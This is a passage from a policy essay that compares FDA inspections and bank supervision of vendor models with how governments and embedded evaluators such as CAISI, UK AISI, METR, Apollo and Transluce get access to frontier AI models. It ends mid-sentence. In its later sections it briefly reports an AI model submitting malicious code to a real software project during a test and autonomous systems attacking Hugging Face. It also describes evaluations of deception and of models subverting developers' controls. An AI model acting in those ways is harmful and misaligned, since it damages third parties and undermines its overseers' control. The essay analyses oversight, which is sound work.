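The FDA's power to inspect comes from 21 U.S.C. 374. Officials who present their credentials and a written notice may, at reasonable times, enter places where a company makes or holds devices and inspect the equipment, materials, containers and labelling. They may also examine records, files, processes and controls that bear on whether a device breaks the law, but only if the device is "restricted", meaning that the FDA has limited its sale or use by regulation or as a condition of premarket approval. This broader power excludes financial and pricing data, most sales and personnel data, and some research data.

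Many devices cleared through 510(k) aren't restricted in this sense, even if patients need a prescription for them. For these devices, officials rely on another part of the same section, which lets them see and copy the records that device regulations require a company to keep, including design files. An inspector can therefore read the detailed design specification that the maker of a lower-risk device doesn't have to submit before sale.

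Section 374 doesn't mention source code. The FDA can argue that code is a product of the design process, which the company must document and control. The company could reply that its specifications and test records meet this duty. That reply would carry some risk, since refusing a lawful inspection is an offence and can bar the company's devices from sale.

Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to require a device maker to send it records that officials could have inspected, either before a visit or instead of one. The FDA then holds a copy of the records, which it must protect under the secrecy laws that cover premarket files.

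A new quality system regulation took effect on 2 February 2026. It incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device manufacturers, and gives inspectors access to internal audit reports, supplier audits, and management's reviews of the quality system. Under the old regulation, companies could withhold these documents, but an inspector could ask a senior manager to certify in writing that the company had carried out the audits and reviews.

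The exemption was meant to encourage candour, since auditors may soften their criticism if they expect a regulator to read it. This is a real drawback of giving inspectors access, although many manufacturers already show such reports to the private bodies that certify them under ISO 13485. But an inspector can learn from an audit report what a company's own staff are worried about, which gives the inspector somewhere to start even if the report contains no code. At Boeing, designees' concerns about repeated MCAS activation never reached the FAA.

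Access to supplier audits may be even more useful for software that a manufacturer buys. The regulation doesn't apply to companies that make only components, so the FDA may never inspect the vendor of a pump's operating system. But if the pump maker has audited the vendor, an FDA inspector can now read the auditor's findings. Their level of detail depends on how much the vendor was willing to show the pump maker.

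## How bank supervisors reach models that banks buy from vendors

Bank supervisors routinely learn about a vendor's model through the bank that bought it, much as an FDA inspector sometimes learns about a vendor's software only from the device maker's audit. A bank may buy the model that estimates which borrowers will default, and the vendor can keep the code secret from both the bank and the government. Supervisors mostly look at how well the bank has checked the model, although the law also lets them examine some vendors directly.

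### Model risk, validation and effective challenge

In joint guidance of 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will stop paying (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models.

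A bank can lose money by using a bad model or by misusing a good one, such as by buying a model developed for credit-card customers and using it to approve loans to restaurants. The agencies expect closer checks on models that affect a large part of a bank's business or serve an important purpose, such as meeting a regulatory requirement.

Validation means finding out whether a model performs as expected and where its limits are. It normally takes place before the bank first uses the model. Validators examine the design, assumptions and data to judge whether the model is conceptually sound. In outcomes analysis, they compare its predictions with actual results. The bank then keeps monitoring the model because customers and the economy change.

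Effective challenge means critical analysis by people who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to report them, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A validator whose bonus depends on the volume of new loans isn't independent, and a validator lacks standing if nobody has to respond to their reports.

### From the examiner to the vendor

An examiner checking a loan-default model that a bank has bought starts with the bank. The examiner can ask for the bank's list of models, its contract with the vendor, the validation report and the minutes of the committee that approved the model, and can question the validators. To answer questions about the design, the bank may have to ask the vendor, which discloses what the contract requires or what it chooses to share. The examiner may have to rely on the bank's summary of the vendor's description, without either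 the examiner or the bank having seen the code.

The FAA also reaches many vendors through their customers, but it treats source code as part of the approved design and can ask to see it. The banking agencies accept in their 2026 guidance that a bank may never receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but they still expect the bank to validate the model.

A vendor may sell the same model to forty banks. Each bank tests it on its own customers and normally doesn't see the others' results, so an error could affect all forty loan books before anyone notices a pattern. An agency that supervises several of these banks could compare their validation reports.

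### The 2011 and 2026 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the earlier guidance, known as SR 11-7, in April 2011. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets. The new guidance is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

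Both versions have a section on models from vendors.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The bank should require the vendor to explain the model's components, design and intended use | The bank should develop an understanding of the model's conceptual soundness, design and development data |
| Tests and limits | The vendor should provide test results and state the model's assumptions and limitations | The bank should understand the model's performance |
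| Missing code | The bank may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking | The same principles apply, with outcomes analysis and monitoring to assess accuracy and reliability |
| Performance after purchase | The bank checks outcomes on its own data, and the vendor monitors the model and informs its clients | The bank checks that the model remains accurate, reliable and fit for purpose |
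| Changes made for one bank | The bank documents and justifies them | The bank documents, justifies and evaluates them |
| Loss of the vendor | The bank keeps as much knowledge in-house as possible and has a contingency plan | No equivalent passage |

In sensitivity analysis, validators change one input at a time and see how the output changes. In benchmarking, they compare the model with another model or data source. In its general discussion of validation, SR 26-2 mentions benchmarking as a practical alternative when validators can't easily evaluate a model's theory.

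Supervisors expect much the same evidence under both texts, but vendors had more of the work under the 2011 version. A bank's purchasing manager could then tell a vendor that supervisors expected test results and a list of limitations. Under SR 26-2, the manager can still ask for them but can't point to a passage about what vendors should provide.

The agencies have also reduced the weight of the guidance. Both SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 were formally issued as guidance, but the Government Accountability Office found that SR 11-7 was in fact a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for not following it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly narrower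 and rules out criticism for non-compliance "alone". In a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies keep the right to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner therefore can't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance on validation, but could act if the bank had risked much of its capital on a model that nobody had checked.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. In 2025, the OCC had already told community banks that its guidance didn't require them to validate models every year.

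An August 2026 rule from the OCC and the FDIC goes in the same direction. It directs examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation, according to a summary by Compliance Alliance. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make supervisory criticism harder, warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). The rule is reasonable where banks produce paperwork that nobody uses, but it is riskier for vendor models because documents are most of what an examiner can see before losses occur.

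### Validating a default model without its code

Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts the chance that a personal loan will default within a year. The vendor supplies a manual and some test results, but no code. The bank makes 20,000 loans, sorts them into five bands by predicted risk, and waits a year.

If a band contains n loans, each with a predicted default probability p, the bank should expect np defaults. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far chance alone typically moves the count, is √(np(1 − p)). For D observed defaults, the bank calculates

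z = (D − np) / √(np(1 − p)).

When the model is right, z falls between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time.

| Band | Loans | Predicted rate | Expected defaults | Observed defaults | Observed rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.5% | 30 | 27 | 0.45% | −0.5 |
| B | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 45 | 0.9% | −0.7 |
| C | 4,000 | 2% | 80 | 76 | 1.9% | −0.5 |
| D | 3,000 | 4% | 120 | 156 | 5.2% | 3.4 |
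| E | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 194 | 9.7% | −0.4 |
| All | 20,000 | 2.4% | 480 | 498 | 2.5% | 0.8 |

The total looks fine, and the model ranks the bands correctly. Band D, however, has 30% more defaults than predicted. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times, if the defaults really are independent. (They often aren't, because a factory closure can push many borrowers into default together, so a careful validator would allow for more variation.)

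The bank can investigate further without the code. Suppose 1,000 of the loans in band D came through an online broker and 2,000 through branches. At a 4% default rate, the bank should expect 40 defaults among the broker loans and 80 among the branch loans, but it finds 74 and 82. The excess is almost entirely in the broker loans. The bank can ask the vendor whether its development data included loans from online brokers, and meanwhile assume a 7.4% default rate for the broker loans. Bankers call this kind of adjustment an overlay, and SR 26-2 recognises outcomes analysis as a basis for one.

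The same table can hide other errors. Suppose that 20 of the 76 defaults in band C came from 2,000 borrowers under 40, and 56 from 2,000 older borrowers. The model predicted a 2% default rate for both groups, but the actual rates were 1% and 2.8%. The errors nearly cancel out, so the bank finds them only if it splits the band by age. The bank also has no outcomes for the applicants it rejected, so the table can't show whether the model wrongly turned away good borrowers.

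With outcomes analysis, the bank must also wait a year for results, and they describe only that year's conditions. Suppose the vendor's program treats any unemployment rate above 8% as 8%, because its development data never went higher. Its predictions may be excellent while unemployment stays around 4%, but in a severe recession it would underestimate defaults.

Anyone reading the code could see the 8% cap. A validator could also find it through sensitivity analysis, by scoring the same applications with unemployment at 6%, 8% and 10% and noticing that the last two results are identical. This works only if the validator thinks to try it and the vendor lets the bank change that input. Benchmarking would help with the delay, since the bank can score today's applicants with its own simple model and look into large disagreements before anyone defaults. But the two models may make the same mistake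 if they were developed from similar credit records.

A small bank would learn much less from its own results. With 300 loans in band D, it should expect 12 defaults, and a true rate of 5.2% would produce about 16. That gives a z of about 1.1, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The bank would need about 1,070 loans in the band for an error of this size to typically give a z of 2. With only 300, it depends heavily on the vendor's own evidence.

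### The binding powers

The agencies' binding powers come from statutes. Under 12 U.S.C. 481, OCC examiners may thoroughly examine all of a national bank's affairs, and the other agencies have similar powers over the banks they supervise. The agencies can also take testimony under oath and issue subpoenas. A bank can't withhold a vendor's manual from an examiner on the grounds that its contract calls the manual confidential. At the largest banks, examiners work on site all year, an arrangement that evaluators of AI models might copy.

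The Bank Service Company Act lets bank agencies regulate and examine certain services that a vendor performs for a bank, to the same extent as if the bank performed them on its own premises (12 U.S.C. 1867(c)). These services include bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar functions. The bank must notify its agency within 30 days of signing the contract or of the start of the service, whichever comes first.

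A vendor that calculates default scores on its own computers and sends them to the bank is probably performing a statistical service. On a plain reading of the Act, examiners could ask for the code, as they could if the bank's own staff had written it. A vendor that sells software for the bank to run itself has a better argument that it supplies a product and performs no service, but that argument is weaker if the vendor also hosts or maintains the model.

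The agencies choose which vendors to examine based on risk, and have traditionally concentrated on firms that process data and payments for many banks. Their rating system for these firms covers audit, management, development and acquisition, and support and delivery. By reviewing these areas, an examiner can learn whether a vendor controls changes to its programs, but not whether a 4% default prediction should have been 5.2%. Client banks can obtain part of the examination report. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell how often examiners have used the Act to read a model's code.

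Congress gave the credit union regulator a similar power in 1998, to prepare for the year 2000 computer problem, and let it expire at the end of 2001. After that, the regulator had to rely on credit unions' own files and vendors' voluntary cooperation.

### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, such as a machine-learning model that predicts defaults. The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank should still use its general risk management to choose suitable controls for these systems.

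In April 2026 the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. By June they were questioning banks privately, in writing and in conversation, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). The formal request does not appear in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, so its questions aren't yet known.

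In the meantime, the OCC (2026) published a framework on 4 November for examining banks' use of "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI after an executive order. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems. Examiners are to give more weight to how much harm a failure could do and how much authority the bank has given the system than to how sophisticated it is. By that reasoning, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

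Vendor risk is one of the framework's sixteen components, and the OCC treats it as part of the evidence that controls work. The framework also allows for banks that may rely on models a vendor updates continuously, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). In the default example, a mid-year update would mix two models' results in one table, and the bank might not know. The law firm notes that the framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations for banks.

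State regulators have gone into more detail. In September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, including many well below the $30 billion mark. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. The argument is persuasive for governance and testing, which any examiner can ask about, but less so when a bank rents a model from a large AI developer and can't find out how the developer trained it.

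### Confidential supervisory information

Banks give supervisors a great deal of information because the law protects what supervisors learn. Confidential supervisory information includes examination reports, ratings and other material that the agencies prepare or collect through supervision. The agencies treat it as their property, even when the bank holds a copy. If the bank or vendor wrote a document for its own business, the bank's copy doesn't become confidential supervisory information just because an examiner has read it. A vendor's manual in the bank's files therefore still depends on contracts and trade-secret law for protection.

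Exemption 8 of FOIA covers the government's copy by letting an agency withhold anything contained in or related to examination, operating or condition reports that it or others prepare for the supervision of financial institutions. Courts have read the exemption broadly. A bank supervisor needs only to show the link to an examination and, since the 2016 amendment, foreseeable harm from release, whereas the FAA and Boeing had to argue about confidentiality and assurances of privacy under Exemption 4.

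This secrecy can make it harder to fix a vendor's model. If an examiner finds that a model underestimates defaults, the bank will want to tell the vendor, but under the OCC's existing rules it generally needs the agency's approval to share supervisory information. In 2026 the FDIC and the OCC proposed to relax their rules (Morrison Foerster, *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*, 2026). Under the FDIC's version, a bank could share such information with certain service providers for business purposes without asking first, but the provider would have to sign a confidentiality agreement that the FDIC could enforce in court. Before releasing material at its own discretion, the FDIC would also consider whether the material contains trade secrets or privileged information.

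Legal protection doesn't prevent hacking, and in April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had gained access to staff emails containing highly sensitive information about banks. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC adopted a common approach to such material, set out in their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026). A bank can identify documents it considers highly sensitive, and examiners then decide with its managers how to handle them. Examiners may read the material on site or directly on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted or summarised copy. They can still take a copy if they need one for the supervisory record.

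The agencies' examples of highly sensitive material include network diagrams and detailed results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system. The examples don't include source code or models, but the list is open-ended, so a bank could ask for a vendor's code to be treated the same way. The agencies also promised to tell affected banks about a material breach within 72 hours of having reason to believe it occurred and identifying which banks it affects. Pape (2026) pointed out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that banks can't enforce this promise, while a binding rule requires them to report their own serious incidents within 36 hours.

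### Privileged documents

A bank's lawyers may also warn in a memo that a vendor's model could discriminate unlawfully against older applicants. Attorney-client privilege normally lets the bank keep this memo from people who sue it. In most federal courts, though, a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to the government loses the privilege against everyone else too. Under that rule, the bank would have to choose between showing the memo to its examiner and keeping it from people who sue.

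Congress removed most of this risk in 2006. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a person who gives information to a federal banking agency in the course of supervision does not waive any privilege against other parties. The bank can therefore still refuse to give the memo to rejected applicants who later sue it. The provision now also covers information given to state bank supervisors, foreign banking authorities and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A companion provision, 12 U.S.C. 1821(t), lets the agencies share such material with other federal agencies without waiving the privilege.

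The protection covers "any person", so it also applies to a vendor that sends its lawyers' advice to a banking agency. But the statute only preserves a privilege that already exists. An engineer's validation report doesn't become privileged just because the bank gave it to an examiner, and source code is rarely privileged. To protect their code, vendors have to rely on trade-secret law and the agencies' confidentiality rules.

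### Bargaining power and tailored supervision

The indirect approach depends on whether banks can get answers from their vendors, and many say they can't. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a report by several trade groups, says service providers are gaining market power and becoming more complex. The American Fintech Council (2026) warned that banks may have limited leverage over large cloud providers and AI developers, and limited visibility into what they do. These groups represent firms that would benefit from lighter duties, so they have some reason to emphasize how little banks can do.

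Regulators have partly accepted the complaint for core providers, the companies that run a bank's main account records. In a request for information, the OCC cited a poll in which institutions rated their satisfaction with core providers at an average of 3.19 out of 5 and the providers' effectiveness at 2.78 (Federal Register, 2025). In September 2026 the agencies said that core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on vendors (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). A bank that can't easily move its accounts to another provider has little bargaining power with its current one.

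The case for tailored supervision starts from cost and risk. The OCC (2026) describes most community banks as well capitalised, well managed and engaged in low-risk activities. Such a bank may have no statistician, and asking it to produce a long validation report on a widely used credit score would cost money and yield little useful information. Its examiner could learn more by checking whether it makes sensible loans and holds enough capital. Hundreds of small banks would also waste effort by putting the same questions to the same vendor.

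This is a good argument for asking less of small banks, but the evidence about the model is still missing. Small banks are the least able to demand documents and, as the default example shows, to find errors in their own results. If many of them use the same model, their combined exposure could be large even though each bank is small. The $30 billion threshold is a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but a poor way to decide which vendor models deserve scrutiny.

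The agencies could fill the gap by examining important vendors themselves under the Bank Service Company Act and sharing more of what they find with client banks. Vendors could also go through one set of checks that many banks can use. *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026) reports that the FDIC has held early talks with trade groups about a body that would certify technology providers after voluntary due diligence. Certification would spare banks some repeated checks, but the vendors with the most market power would have the least need to volunteer. Each bank would also still have to check whether a model suits its own borrowers, which a certificate couldn't establish.

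Banks remain responsible for now. Under guidance on third-party risk that the agencies proposed in September 2026, a bank would remain liable for what its service providers do when they carry out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Comments are open until 16 December, and the final guidance will not be binding, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). A bank could therefore be liable for a vendor's mistakes even if it lacked the bargaining power to check for them.

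## What government evaluators of AI models can see today

US officials who test AI models see only what each developer agrees to show them. No statute gives them powers comparable to those of bank examiners, who can order a bank to open its files. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does much of this testing.

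### The CAISI agreements

NIST's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 5 May 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the current administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

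By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The agreements also cover testing after release, joint research and information sharing. NIST expects the agreements to lead to voluntary product improvements. If CAISI finds a dangerous flaw, it can tell the developer, but NIST mentioned no power to make the developer fix it or hold back the model.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, meaning the filters and training that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 hacking problems, but its safeguards stop it from attempting 55 of those 60. An evaluator with only the public version would record five successes. That fairly measures what an ordinary customer can do with the model, but understates what a criminal could do after bypassing the safeguards or a foreign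 government could do after stealing the weights. With both versions, the evaluator can measure the model's ability and the effect of the safeguards separately. The FDA similarly tells device makers to judge risk before considering any risk controls.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret questions. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. But NIST didn't publish the agreements with its announcement, which leaves out most of the information needed for a comparison with the FAA or FDA.

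| Subject | What NIST announced | What the announcement omits |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Testing before and after release | Whether developers can log CAISI's questions, and how long each test lasts |
| Weights | Testing in classified environments | Whether CAISI holds a copy of any unreleased model |
| Documents | Information-sharing | Which documents developers provide, and whether CAISI can insist on them |
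| Publication | Nothing | Whether a developer can redact, delay or veto a report |

Classified testing has to run on approved computers, but these might belong to the government or to a cloud company cleared for classified work. If they belong to a cloud company, officials might never have a copy of the model's weights.

Anthropic has disclosed a little more about sharing documents. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it gave American and British government testers versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents about the safeguards. This is closer to the FDA's practice than API access alone, but Anthropic chose what to hand over, while the FDA asks every applicant for the same documents.

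### A second channel for models that can hack

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up a narrower scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Its text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark, which models count as "covered frontier models". The order then directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

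- A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Access comes with "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and with limits on use and disclosure. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or clearance before release. So the 30 days are the maximum a willing developer offers, and the government can't extend them even if a test finds something worrying.

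The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also expected participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and test results, and noted that sensitive details gathered in federal systems could attract attackers.

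The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. This is a fair criticism of a classified test, since a developer that disagrees with the result can hardly ask independent experts to review it.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The order doesn't define "access", so the public can't tell whether officials receive an API account, a copy of the weights or something in between.

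The administration has also gone beyond voluntary testing at least once. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers presumably take this into account when they negotiate voluntary access.

### CAISI falls silent

CAISI's position has become less certain since May. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November. Members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped.

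Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and increase its budget, which is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

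Testing by CAISI may still be useful even if its results aren't published, because a developer can fix what CAISI finds. But the FDA publishes decision summaries for many devices, and even the FAA released some of its papers on the 737 MAX. Without published reports or agreements, outsiders can't tell what CAISI concluded or whether it had enough access to support its conclusions.

In late September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord that included independent audits (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). The administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies' compliance, according to ABC News.

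### Consent in Britain, compulsion in the European Union

The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 without a statutory power to demand models, so it too tests them by agreement with developers. The institute has published more about its access than CAISI has. Its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) describes tests of two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, on a simulated company network.

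During a July 2026 test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario and published its findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Evidently, a government evaluator can publish bad news about a developer that cooperates with it. But the reports don't establish that the institute holds any model's weights, and a developer unhappy with a report could offer less access next time.

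Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require developers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, to hand over documents and information. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself if the documents were not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. An alert from the Act's scientific panel may prompt such a risk investigation.

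An evaluation could then go as follows:

1. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards.
2. The Commission sends a formal request that gives its legal basis, purpose and reasons, sets a deadline, and states the fine for refusing.
3. The developer provides access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
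4. The AI Office carries out the evaluation, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do it.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion, compared with the FAA's $1 million per violation.

Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. The Commission could argue that weights fall under "further appropriate technical means", and a developer could respond that API access is enough. The omission matters because training code reveals little about how a finished model behaves.

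Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may request only the data strictly necessary for their task, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. The FAA's retention agreements have no close equivalent to this duty to delete, and the records kept under them are permanent. Deletion reduces the harm from a later breach, but it also prevents officials from going back to the evidence after an accident.

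The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to tell how willing it is to use Article 92 or how a developer would respond. The Act gives a defence ministry little help because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some private organisations now have broader access than any government evaluator is publicly known to have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access because outsiders have usually tested the last version of a model shortly before release, while some of the worst risks arise earlier, when the company is using the model internally. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Apollo maintains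 that a test of the final version could not have caught the problem. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it does embedded evaluation itself, but the 737 MAX supports the general point, since MCAS became dangerous through a change made in the middle of development.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likens them to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits their working arrangements better than their legal position, because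 bank examiners have statutory powers, whereas METR has an agreement with Anthropic.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said rival developers could have used the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important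 evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

A reader therefore gets METR's judgment and an idea of what is missing, but can't check the reasoning. The public received something similar about the 737 MAX's return to service, but METR's judgment is an improvement because it comes from an organisation that didn't approve the product. Despite the gaps, the report prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

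OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar employee-like access in September. The programme the company announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is more limited. Four organisations are taking part, each with its own subject. Some of the terms below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training.

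| Evaluator | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Six staff for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
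| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, and their written reasoning |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Analysis of model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. It may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

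Two of the terms come close to a veto on particular subjects. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the worst deception it found were in such a model, the public wouldn't learn of it, although the complete report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes over access and redactions can also go to that committee.

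The other term limits what Apollo can publish from what employees say. If an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also slows informal warnings of the kind that never reached the FAA from Boeing's designees.

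Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of evaluators but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

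The complaint about Slack is serious. The plainest evidence that Boeing had misled the FAA was a message from its chief technical pilot to a colleague, and no design document would have contained it. But Transluce can read many transcripts from earlier training and testing, which is more than CAISI is publicly known to receive. It also takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, devices and workspace, and will report every request for further access that OpenAI turns down.

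### What a defence buyer can ask for

The contract determines what access a military buyer gets, and the default terms depend on whether the software is commercial. Under its purchasing rules, the Pentagon normally acquires commercial software under the licence offered to the public, unless that licence conflicts with procurement law or doesn't meet the user's needs. The seller generally doesn't have to provide technical information that it doesn't customarily give other customers. A developer that sells API access but not its weights can therefore offer the Pentagon the same arrangement. If the Pentagon wants the weights, test records or a description of the training data, it has to negotiate for them.

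The government's position is much stronger for software built to its own order. It normally receives unlimited rights in the software if it pays for all the development, restricted rights if the developer pays for everything, and something in between if the funding is mixed. But a right to use source code is of little value unless the contract also requires someone to deliver the code.

The Pentagon's guidance for these purchases, *Acquisition of other than commercial computer software and computer software documentation*, tells officials to work out what they will need over the software's whole life. As far as practicable, they should consider regular delivery of source code, build procedures, test results, data sets and anything else required to test and run the program. Where a company has developed the software at least partly with its own money, officials should also consider two alternatives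 to taking a copy of the code:

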